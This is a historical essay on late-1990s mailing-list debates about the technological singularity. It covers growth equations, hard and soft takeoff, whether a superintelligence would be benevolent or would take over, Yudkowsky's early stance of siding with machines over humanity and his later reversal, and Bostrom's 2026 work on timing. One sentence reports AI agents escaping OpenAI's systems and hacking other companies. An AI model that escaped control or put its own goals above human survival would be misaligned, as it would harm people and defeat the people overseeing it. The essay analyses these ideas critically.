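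Finney answered the same evening that computers might have to pass a threshold before they mattered. He said they still did a tiny share of the world's thinking, but at current rates they would do most of it within a few decades. If people could also give them good methods for solving problems, the world's problem-solving ability might grow by factors of thousands and then millions. Hanson replied that this would give a doubling time of perhaps two years, which he wasn't sure was fast enough for Vinge. Finney also suspected that economic growth was the wrong measure, because laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, but Hanson said that laboratories had always done so.

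Yudkowsky had a simpler argument, in an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". Hanson quoted it as the closest thing to a coherent case for explosive growth that he had seen. Engineers double the speed of computers about every two years, the trend that people on the list called Moore's law. Suppose that computers reach human equivalence and take over the engineering. They need two years for the next doubling. They now think twice as fast, so the doubling after that takes two years of their own time but only one on the calendar, and the next takes six months. The total is

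2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

at which point computing power is infinite.

This sum depends on every doubling needing the same amount of work. If each doubling instead needs g times as much work as the last, it takes g/2 times as long, and the total is 4/(2 − g) years for g below 2. At g = 1.5, the explosion takes eight years instead of four. At g = 2, the work gets harder exactly as fast as the workers speed up, so every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last.

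Yudkowsky replied within hours that the model was an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument. He said it was not even a plausible scenario, since nothing justified assuming that the doublings would go on forever or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still thought it underestimated the speed of change, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. In December 1996 he had listed the doubling argument as an "attention-catcher" in his plan for the form letter, and Sullivan had warned him that a shaky extrapolation would put off the readers most worth reaching.

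Hanson still criticised Yudkowsky's model in September 1998. If the doubling time depends on all human thinking, it should have shrunk as the population tripled after 1930, but it had not shrunk in proportion. If it depends only on the thinking that goes into computer research, then doubling the number of researchers next year should halve the doubling time, and Hanson didn't believe that either. The second test is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, because doubling the number of engineers makes them get in each other's way, which doubling their thinking speed would not do. But faster engineers would still have to wait for factories and experiments. Sullivan took up Finney's earlier point about the form letter, that this feedback loop was already running, and saw no reason for it to become explosive.

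### Moravec's equations

A few months after the symposium, Hans Moravec tried to find out how much feedback a singularity needs. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he wrote W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers, and assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = e^W. If a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady rate without help from computers, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, V = −1/t, which goes to infinity at t = 0. Moravec thought a mixture of the two was most realistic, and in that case speed also goes to infinity.

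He called V = e^W "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. If speed grew only in proportion to knowledge, growth was exponential and there was no singularity. But he was surprised to find that a singularity still occurred if speed grew as the square of knowledge, a much weaker assumption than V = e^W.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced all this with one equation for a growing quantity x that starts at 1:

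dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with the solution x = (n/(n − t))^n.

This becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 puts the singularity at time 1, an exponent of 1.1 puts it at time 10, and 1.01 puts it at time 100. The exponent has to fall all the way to 1 for there to be no singularity at any finite time. The sum with g is a version of the same thing, where g = 1 corresponds to an exponent of 2 and g = 2 to an exponent of 1.

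Nothing physical becomes infinite, so any such equation must stop applying at some point. There is also the question of where the exponent comes from. Finney, who had shown the list some similar mathematics, wrote in November 1999 that knowledge probably could not keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns diminish and large numbers of computers and people are hard to coordinate. Hanson had a more basic complaint, that such exercises reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth. He proposed starting from equations that had already explained some growth, for example

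dY/dt = F₁^a₁ × F₂^a₂ × …,

where Y is output, the Fs are inputs such as machines, population and technology, and every a is below 1. More of any single input brings diminishing returns. But if the exponents add up to more than 1, increasing all the inputs together brings increasing returns, and a new technology matters most if it tips the total over that line. When every input grows in step with output, this is Moravec's equation, with the sum of the as as its exponent. Hanson and Moravec were therefore asking about the same number, and Hanson's advantage was that he proposed to estimate it from history.

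### Hanson's growth argument

Hanson had worked on the economics before the symposium, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998). Consumption per person was doubling about every 35 years, while computing power was doubling every two. Many enthusiasts expected the economy to start growing as fast as computing power.

Hanson argued that a new technology can raise economic growth a lot only if it improves the worst project that anyone still bothers to fund, which means improving almost every kind of capital at once. Otherwise the inputs that lag behind become bottlenecks. A technology that makes a moderate number of projects much better may leave growth unchanged, because investors compete to start each project as soon as it looks barely worthwhile, and this race uses up most of the extra profit. Even free generation of electricity would make only a small difference at first,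 he wrote, because most of what consumers pay for is distribution.

Hanson allowed that growth could become explosive. His model has a slow mode, in which people's impatience limits investment, and a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits it. He estimated that saving, measured against the share of returns that investors keep for themselves, had risen from 13% in 1750 to 68% in 1995. If that trend continued, the figure would reach nearly 100% around 2150, and the economy would enter the fast mode. The projection is rough, since the 1750 figure comes from two countries. The fast mode also requires that investment, on balance, benefits people other than the investors.

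In his comment for the symposium, he applied similar reasoning to intelligence. If people become smarter, or their computers faster, some kinds of production become cheaper and output jumps once, but growth need not be faster afterwards. People also make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and factory workers improve more and more slowly with practice. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, but steadily, without the acceleration that a feedback loop should produce.

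On 27 September, Hanson told the list that he had never said the singularity wouldn't happen, only that its supporters had not made a coherent case. The best case he knew was one of his own, that the time the world economy takes to double had fallen over history in a few fairly distinct steps, and that another such step might bring it down to two years within the next few decades. He guessed that growth was limited by how fast the working population could grow, and that uploads or AIs would cause the next step by removing that limit.

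An economy that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty years, but at the rates Hanson gave for 1995 it would only double. So Hanson, the list's leading sceptic about speed, gave "substantial credence" to a change far beyond anything in economic history, and much sooner than his paper had suggested three months earlier.

### Whether an AI could improve itself quickly

In his comment, More attacked two assumptions. The first was that superintelligence would follow quickly once AI reached the human level. Humans already have human-level intelligence, he pointed out, and their cognitive scientists have not made anyone much smarter. Speed alone would not help enough because, as Vinge himself had said, a very fast dog still can't play chess.

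In *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection anyone had raised. His answer concerned a "seed AI", a program that can improve its own design and may start well below the human level. An AI that matched people at everything else would already be far better than they are at programming, and it could rewrite itself, which a brain can't do. He described its progress in terms of power (raw computing), efficiency (how much intelligence the program gets out of that power) and intelligence, which it uses to raise its efficiency. Each gain in intelligence either leads to another gain or it doesn't, so he expected a long bottleneck and then a sudden jump well past the human level. He conceded that the AI might first stall near the human level, for ten years at most.

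Hanson asked what this was based on, if not other cases of growing intelligence. He concluded from those cases that easy improvements come first, that whole societies improve together, and that big wins are rare. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that the rise of the Cro-Magnons was sudden and that the history of AI was "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". In any case, he argued, a seed AI would be optimising itself, whereas evolution had optimised humans.

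Hanson replied that sudden events in history had changed rates of growth, not levels. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not multiply by a hundred in a few years. He also argued that if half a dozen insights explained most of AI, somebody could write them on one page, and anyone who read it would be nearly as good as an expert. Yudkowsky responded by listing five insights in a sentence each. He added that the main idea of general relativity can be stated in two sentences but takes years to understand. This answers Hanson's second objection fairly well, but it does not show that a machine would find the next five insights quickly.

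The participants never agreed on how to settle the question. Yudkowsky rejected every historical analogy, including those that supported his own view. Hanson asked him to define "rapidly" and "short time", and suggested measuring a mind by the income it could earn, but Yudkowsky did not take this up. He wrote that he could fake an impressive graph of power, intelligence and speed, but that it would be "a statistical lie". This was honest, but it left readers with little to check. He estimated that, with a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project and hardware equal to one human brain, he could build a superhuman AI within five years, and that the singularity would come between an hour and a year later.

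### More's surge and Sandberg's brakes

More also denied that everything would change within days or weeks of superintelligence arriving. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before the gains showed up in productivity. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which change would speed up more than ever before but large improvements in intelligence would take years, decades or even centuries.

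He allowed one exception, for a world that already had full nanotechnology and robotics. This exception is large because people who expected a fast change usually expected a superintelligence to invent nanotechnology soon. Bostrom thought superintelligence and nanotechnology would each lead to the other fairly soon. Yudkowsky also relied on this expectation, though he admitted he was taking Drexler's word for what nanotechnology could do.

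Sandberg asked whether a small group could pull far ahead of everyone else. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, and recent ones had spread faster than older ones. By 1998 a sizeable share of Swedes had a mobile phone, though they still called it the "yuppie's teddy bear" after its early owners. An advanced group also gains by trading with others, which spreads what it knows. And as knowledge grows, people have to specialise, so a project needs experts in more fields. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy.

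If he was right, Clemmensen's team of one was far too small. But the estimate is for human specialists, each of whom takes years to train. A mind that could learn a new field in an afternoon would not need a small nation of specialists, so the argument returns to the point on which Clemmensen and Sandberg had disagreed in May. Sandberg himself said that intelligence amplification would speed up both growth and its spread, and that he could not tell which effect would be stronger.

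### Vinge's odds

Vinge was already using the language of takeoffs before the statement that Hanson posted for him on 16 September 1998. In his comment for the symposium, Hanson quotes the phrase "soft take-off", apparently from Vinge, with a length of "about a century". In his written replies, Vinge mentions both hard and soft takeoffs, and hopes for a soft one because it would be safer. In the September statement he made the terms into a classification with three possibilities, which were no singularity (or none that anyone can recognise), a hard takeoff, and a soft takeoff. By 2005 he was describing a hard takeoff as one that might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, and a soft one as taking years.

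The statement also included a ranking, dated 15 September, which Vinge called foolish even as he gave it. From most to least likely, it ran:

1. A very hard takeoff from fine-grained distributed systems, meaning large numbers of small processes working together.
2. No singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.
3. Intelligence amplification, tied with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's picture of humanity and its machines as a single organism, which Vinge expected to take off very gently.

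Vinge thus ranked the most abrupt outcome first and no singularity second, with the gradual changes that More and Sandberg expected below both. In his replies, he explained the second ranking with an imagined rule, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. If hardware power doubled every two years, software would then improve by the same small amount with each doubling. Vinge did not claim the rule was true, but he thought repeated failures of large software projects would be a sign of it.

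### What has happened since

Clemmensen's decade ended in 2006 without a singularity. Yudkowsky had worn T-shirts reading "Singularity 2005", though he called that a target and not a prediction, and Vinge's range of dates runs to 2030. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject again at length in 2008. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, part of that debate, Yudkowsky doubted that giving Intel's engineers ten-year-old computers would return Moore's law to its pace of ten years before.

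## Whether it would be good, and whether anyone could steer it

The faster the change, the less time people would have to correct a mistake. In 1998 Yudkowsky expected a very fast change, but this didn't worry him much because he believed a superintelligence would find out what was right and do it. Bostrom explained in the same symposium why it might not.

### Yudkowsky's case for the singularity

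Yudkowsky opened his comment by warning readers that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not to humanity. He did not know whether singularities upgrade the species that start them or take them apart for spare atoms. If it came down to "Us or Them", he wrote, he was with Them. His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Questions of morality are questions of truth, so there is an ultimate good even if nobody has found it.
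2. Superintelligent minds would be better than humans at working out what it is, more likely to be influenced by it, and better equipped to bring it about.
3. Until somebody knows the ultimate good, the best goal is therefore to create higher intelligence, which he called "an excellent interim approximation".
4. The moral value of what comes after the singularity probably far outweighs humanity's, so this goal comes first even if humans lose by it.

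He did not think objections could do much to weaken this view, because superintelligences would think of any rational objection themselves and would change course or shut down. If they exterminated someone, he thought, their reasons would be so good that the victim, once upgraded to their level, would agree.

The second premise is the weak one, because it combines three claims. A superintelligence would probably be good at finding truths and at getting things done, but it might not care about the moral truths it found. A skilled con man knows what other people mean by "wrong" and cheats them anyway. The reply to objections has the same gap, since a mind could think of an excellent moral objection to its plans and still carry them out.

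Yudkowsky also thought that giving an AI fixed goals was dangerous. An AI with the goal "serve humans" might come to count robots as humans, or extermination as service. He preferred an AI whose goals rested only on logic. He argued that if its reasoning went wrong, its goals would lose their support and it would stop. The example illustrates well how hard it is to write a goal down, but the remedy is less convincing, because an AI could hold a goal just as firmly on the basis of a bad argument.

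He allowed that morality might instead be arbitrary, different for each observer, and a product of evolution. In that case he "could be suicidally wrong", though he added that immortality and godhood might be worth the risk. He went ahead because he ranked rational goals, even hypothetical ones, above arbitrary ones.

Ten years later Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed from memory how he had justified this in 1997. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, and let D be the difference that building a superintelligence would make if it does. If life has no meaning, all outcomes are worth the same, so building one makes no difference:

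expected gain = p × D + (1 − p) × 0 = pD.

However small p is, the decision to build depends only on D. He took D to be positive, since humans had failed to find the meaning of life and a superintelligence might succeed. His mistake was to set the second term to zero. People who don't want to die would still not want to die in a universe without ultimate purpose, and for them that term could be an enormous loss.

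### Bostrom's park benches

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to have the values of its creators and to keep the most fundamental of them. He thought it was a mistake to assume that any sufficiently intelligent being would "revolt" and take up some worthy cause. At most, that was a law of human psychology, which a superintelligence need not share. Its sole purpose could be to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He wrote that the only implausible part of this example was that anyone would choose to build such a thing.

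Bostrom drew from this a "track hypothesis", which held that a fairly small number of values are likely to be popular among influential people when the first superintelligence appears. Each corresponds to an end state that contains as much as possible of whatever is valued, and once events are on the track to one of these states, they will continue until they reach it. Things could still go wrong if the superintelligence got values that nobody intended, but he said this would take "a serious mistake".

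These two views lead to opposite advice for a builder. If Yudkowsky was right, the builder should leave out specific goals and reach superintelligence by the quickest route, because the machine will find better goals than any human could supply. Choosing its goals, as Bostrom's view requires, would mean installing the kind of arbitrary goal Yudkowsky warned against. If Bostrom was right, the choice of goals is the most important decision in the project, because the machine will never improve on them, and leaving them out would leave the values of the future to chance.

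Bostrom had the better argument because he had to assume only that a mind can be very good at achieving things without wanting the right things, while Yudkowsky had to assume that moral truth exists and that every sufficiently intelligent mind would obey it. But Bostrom passed quickly over the serious mistake of giving such a mind the wrong goals, as if competent builders would usually avoid it. Yudkowsky's example of "serve humans" suggests that the mistake would be easy to make.

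### Clemmensen on delay

Clemmensen had given much the same practical advice in 1996 without any theory of morality. He used the letter S, in the paper that Broderick reposted, for whatever entity or culture the singularity produces. He argued that S will be either good or bad. Any delay is likely to be futile if S is bad, and if S is good, delay denies its benefits to everyone who dies in the meantime, while more species and ecosystems disappear. Clemmensen thought that using the extra time to design a good S would also be futile, because either another group would produce S first or S would turn out good or bad regardless of the designers' efforts.

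He therefore thought S should come as soon as possible. He wrote that if S was achievable in the short term, most human activity apart from maintaining civilization and working towards S was "simply make-work".

The argument fails if the singularity will turn out badly, even if nobody can change how it turns out. If it is going to kill everyone, few people would call a ten-year delay futile, because it would give them up to ten more years of life. Whether to hurry therefore depends on how likely the singularity is to be good, and Clemmensen gave no estimate of that.

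He also gave a reason to think the builders' choices might make a lasting difference. He worried that the first people to join his human-computer partnership might have an agenda, perhaps a racist, fascist or communist one. The system might then "do something weird" until it outgrew their ideas. He did not explain why it would outgrow them, and if Bostrom was right about fundamental values, it might never do so. Even if it did, it could do permanent harm first, since on Clemmensen's timetable it would control a good deal of industry within weeks.

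His point about rival groups is stronger, but it supports a different conclusion. If a careless group is about to finish first, a careful group gains nothing by waiting alone. But the careless group's choices still matter, so the careful group has a reason to persuade it to wait too.

Clemmensen did think people could do something about the first few weeks. Frightened governments or companies might try to shut down the computer networks, which would wreck the economy and probably fail to stop the system. Or people might realise that their jobs no longer mattered and stop turning up before machines were ready to deliver food and run power stations.

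### Whether the machines would take over

Nielsen thought it far from certain that superintelligence would lead to what he called "Dominant AI", a machine that seizes control of every area in which humans care about being in charge. He pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for President. He also argued that humans and bacteria could both be called the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly occupy different niches. Machines might likewise want something that people hardly use, and people might even use the machines, as they use the mould that produces penicillin.

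Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria. He suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. He added that, unfortunately, this might still leave "second and third rate superhumans" stuck on Earth with everyone else.

Nielsen showed that intelligence does not by itself lead to dominance, but whether a machine leaves people alone depends on its goals. A machine whose goal was to make as many park benches as possible would have a use for all the matter on Earth. It could destroy what people need without any ambition to rule them, just as people have destroyed the habitats of many animals without wanting to govern them.

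Sandberg also asked whether the first people to own a new technology could dominate everyone else. He thought the technology would have to be practically unstoppable, and its owners would have to be far enough ahead to detect and prevent every rival effort and willing to use it despite the risk of desperate counterattacks. The United States had not achieved such dominance with nuclear weapons. Sandberg expected superintelligence to emerge among competing groups and early prototypes, so no one would get such a lead. This argument is much less reassuring if the transition takes a few days rather than a decade.

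Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, thought that ordinary people would keep some influence over whoever went through the singularity. He reasoned that anyone who wanted physical power would still have to deal with the rest of humanity, some of whom would be outraged. Vinge disagreed because he expected superhumans to have their own infrastructure soon.

### Vinge on haste and inevitability

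David Brin believed a singularity was likely partly because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". Weapons of mass destruction were spreading, and he thought everyone was doomed without a rapid growth in sanity and wisdom. He wondered whether people could design their artificial successors to think of themselves as human. Vinge agreed that self-destruction was quite plausible, but he pointed out that his own version of the singularity could also destroy humanity as a side effect.

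Yudkowsky's comment presented the singularity as both good and practically inevitable. It moved Vinge, who wanted to say "Yes, yes!", but his reaction made him suspicious because many of the most successful ideologies had made the same two claims, whether or not they were true. He thought Yudkowsky could still be right, since sometimes a thing really is both good and inevitable. He recommended watching events, comparing them with the scenarios people had imagined, and taking part as constructively as possible.

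Believing that something is both inevitable and good can discourage people from checking either belief. There seems little point in asking whether it is good if it will happen anyway, and few people will look for ways to stop something good. Clemmensen had written that S might end all human life, but that people should not worry about this, because S was inevitable and would do it only "after due consideration".

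Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff and thought that a hard takeoff during an arms race was one of the few really deadly possibilities. He imagined two countries with military superintelligence programmes, each convinced that whoever finished first would win for good. They spied on each other with better and better technology, until the race came down to a few final hours in which both sides took very big chances. He wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

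Yudkowsky feared a slow approach to the singularity more than a fast one. He expected a slow approach to include war with nanotechnological weapons, which he thought would be worse than nuclear war, and he thought reaching the singularity quickly through AI would avoid that danger. This was a better reason for haste than anything in his moral theory, because it requires only that rushing be less risky than waiting, not that superintelligence be benevolent in every case. But in 1998 he could hardly compare the two risks, since he put the risk of a badly motivated superintelligence close to zero.

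### The Singularitarians

Some of the singularity's supporters soon wanted a place to work on it without arguing about whether it was desirable. On 5 April 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) announced in *LIST* a separate email list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. It was to open on 11 April, although its charter gives the month as March, apparently by mistake.

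Yudkowsky called the Extropians list the new list's parent and repeated common complaints that its members did not discuss what to do now, that none of them had the resources to do anything, and that there were too many bad posts. The new list was for announcements, business plans, requests for help and offers of web space. He would approve each member himself and planned to adjust the admission standards to supply and demand. Because Singularitarians had plenty of brains but not much money, he was prepared to admit any millionaire who "might" be interested.

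The charter excluded philosophy, ethics and any discussion of "whether a future is desirable in principle", and referred such questions back to the Extropians. Members could still briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal for immediate action. This was a sensible way to keep a mailing list on topic, but it also meant that the people most interested in building a superintelligence had set aside the question Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagreed on.

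### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky described his reversal in a series of blog posts in September 2008. The posts are recollections meant to teach a lesson, and he admitted that he was unsure of some dates. His 1998 comment confirms his earlier view, and his posts to other lists confirm that he had changed it by 2004.

Yudkowsky traced the original error to his childhood. Adults kept telling him that intelligence had nothing to do with being a good person, and he thought this was obviously false, since he had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics. He concluded that superintelligence must imply "supermorality". He gave a similar account on another list in December 2004, writing that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs [superintelligences]".

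Yudkowsky writes in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that his first doubt came in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on AI. Yudkowsky did not want Atkins to pay for something he would regret. He also saw that such people would have a reason to support a rival project that respected their preference. So he began to work out how to write a "fallback morality" into an AI, in case superintelligences did not get their motives from pure logic.

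Yudkowsky developed this into a long technical work, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which described the design features that a benevolent AI would need. At first it changed his plans very little. He recalled in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* that in 2001 he still regarded Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life was meaningless. He dropped a 1999 idea for an open-source Manhattan Project, but he still intended to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money.

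Yudkowsky dated the real break to late 2002. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he credited it to an unfinished science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes. Like human intelligence and natural selection, the effect pushed the future into a narrow range of possibilities, though it was neither intelligent nor a product of evolution. He called anything that does this an "optimization process", and saw that a powerful one could steer the future anywhere, depending on the function that ranks its outcomes, and that nothing about the process itself would make it lead to a good outcome.

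Yudkowsky then reexamined his 1997 design and decided that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. It would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. This outcome is close to Bostrom's universe of park benches. Bostrom had made the essential point to him four years earlier, in the same symposium, but Yudkowsky credits his own story in his account.

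Yudkowsky described the practical result in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*: "I knew I had to stop." He would not write code until he knew how to make an AI safe. He also answered an argument he had once used himself, that a careful project only lets a careless one win. He replied that being the best available project is no help if it still kills everyone. This is right, but it doesn't address what to do about the careless project. In his December 2004 post he had called a self-improving AI easier to build than a Friendly one, so a careless project would have an advantage.

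He later included the reversal in a list of propositions that he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to deny. Among them were "AIs are not automatically nice" and "moral internalism is false". His second premise in 1998 had depended on moral internalism, which is roughly the view that anyone who recognises what is right is thereby motivated to do it. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and found the rest too full of jargon to judge.

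By 2025 Yudkowsky thought the danger was too great for any project to go ahead on existing knowledge. He co-wrote *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute is now called. *The Problem* said that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It said such an AI would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that governments could avert catastrophe with a sufficiently aggressive policy response. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* by giving away a thousand copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". Their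 review of the year included AI agents that had got out of OpenAI's systems and hacked other companies.

### Bostrom on when to build it

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to Clemmensen's question about delay. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary mortality, rather than to Russian roulette. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

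The simplest version compares life expectancies. Suppose people would live L₀ more years without superintelligence and L₁ with it, if all goes well, and that a catastrophe kills everyone at once with probability p. Launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × L₁ > L₀, that is, when p < 1 − L₀/L₁.

On Bostrom's assumptions, lives would be more than thirty times longer, so the limit on risk is about 97%. He does not conclude from this that a 97% risk is acceptable. His more complicated models allow for progress in safety, a preference for years that come sooner, and extra years mattering less to people who already have many.

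Like Clemmensen, he counts the people who die waiting. But he also weighs the bad outcome, and he assumes safety research can make it less likely, so some delay can be worthwhile. For many settings of the models, he recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract, which Marginal Revolution quotes in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

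In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström described the paper as a case for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper does not settle which timing would minimise existential risk. Bostrom's note to the online version says he had planned to analyse this too, but left it out because the text was already too long. Such an analysis would also count future generations, who would lose everything in a catastrophe but very little if their ancestors waited a few more decades.
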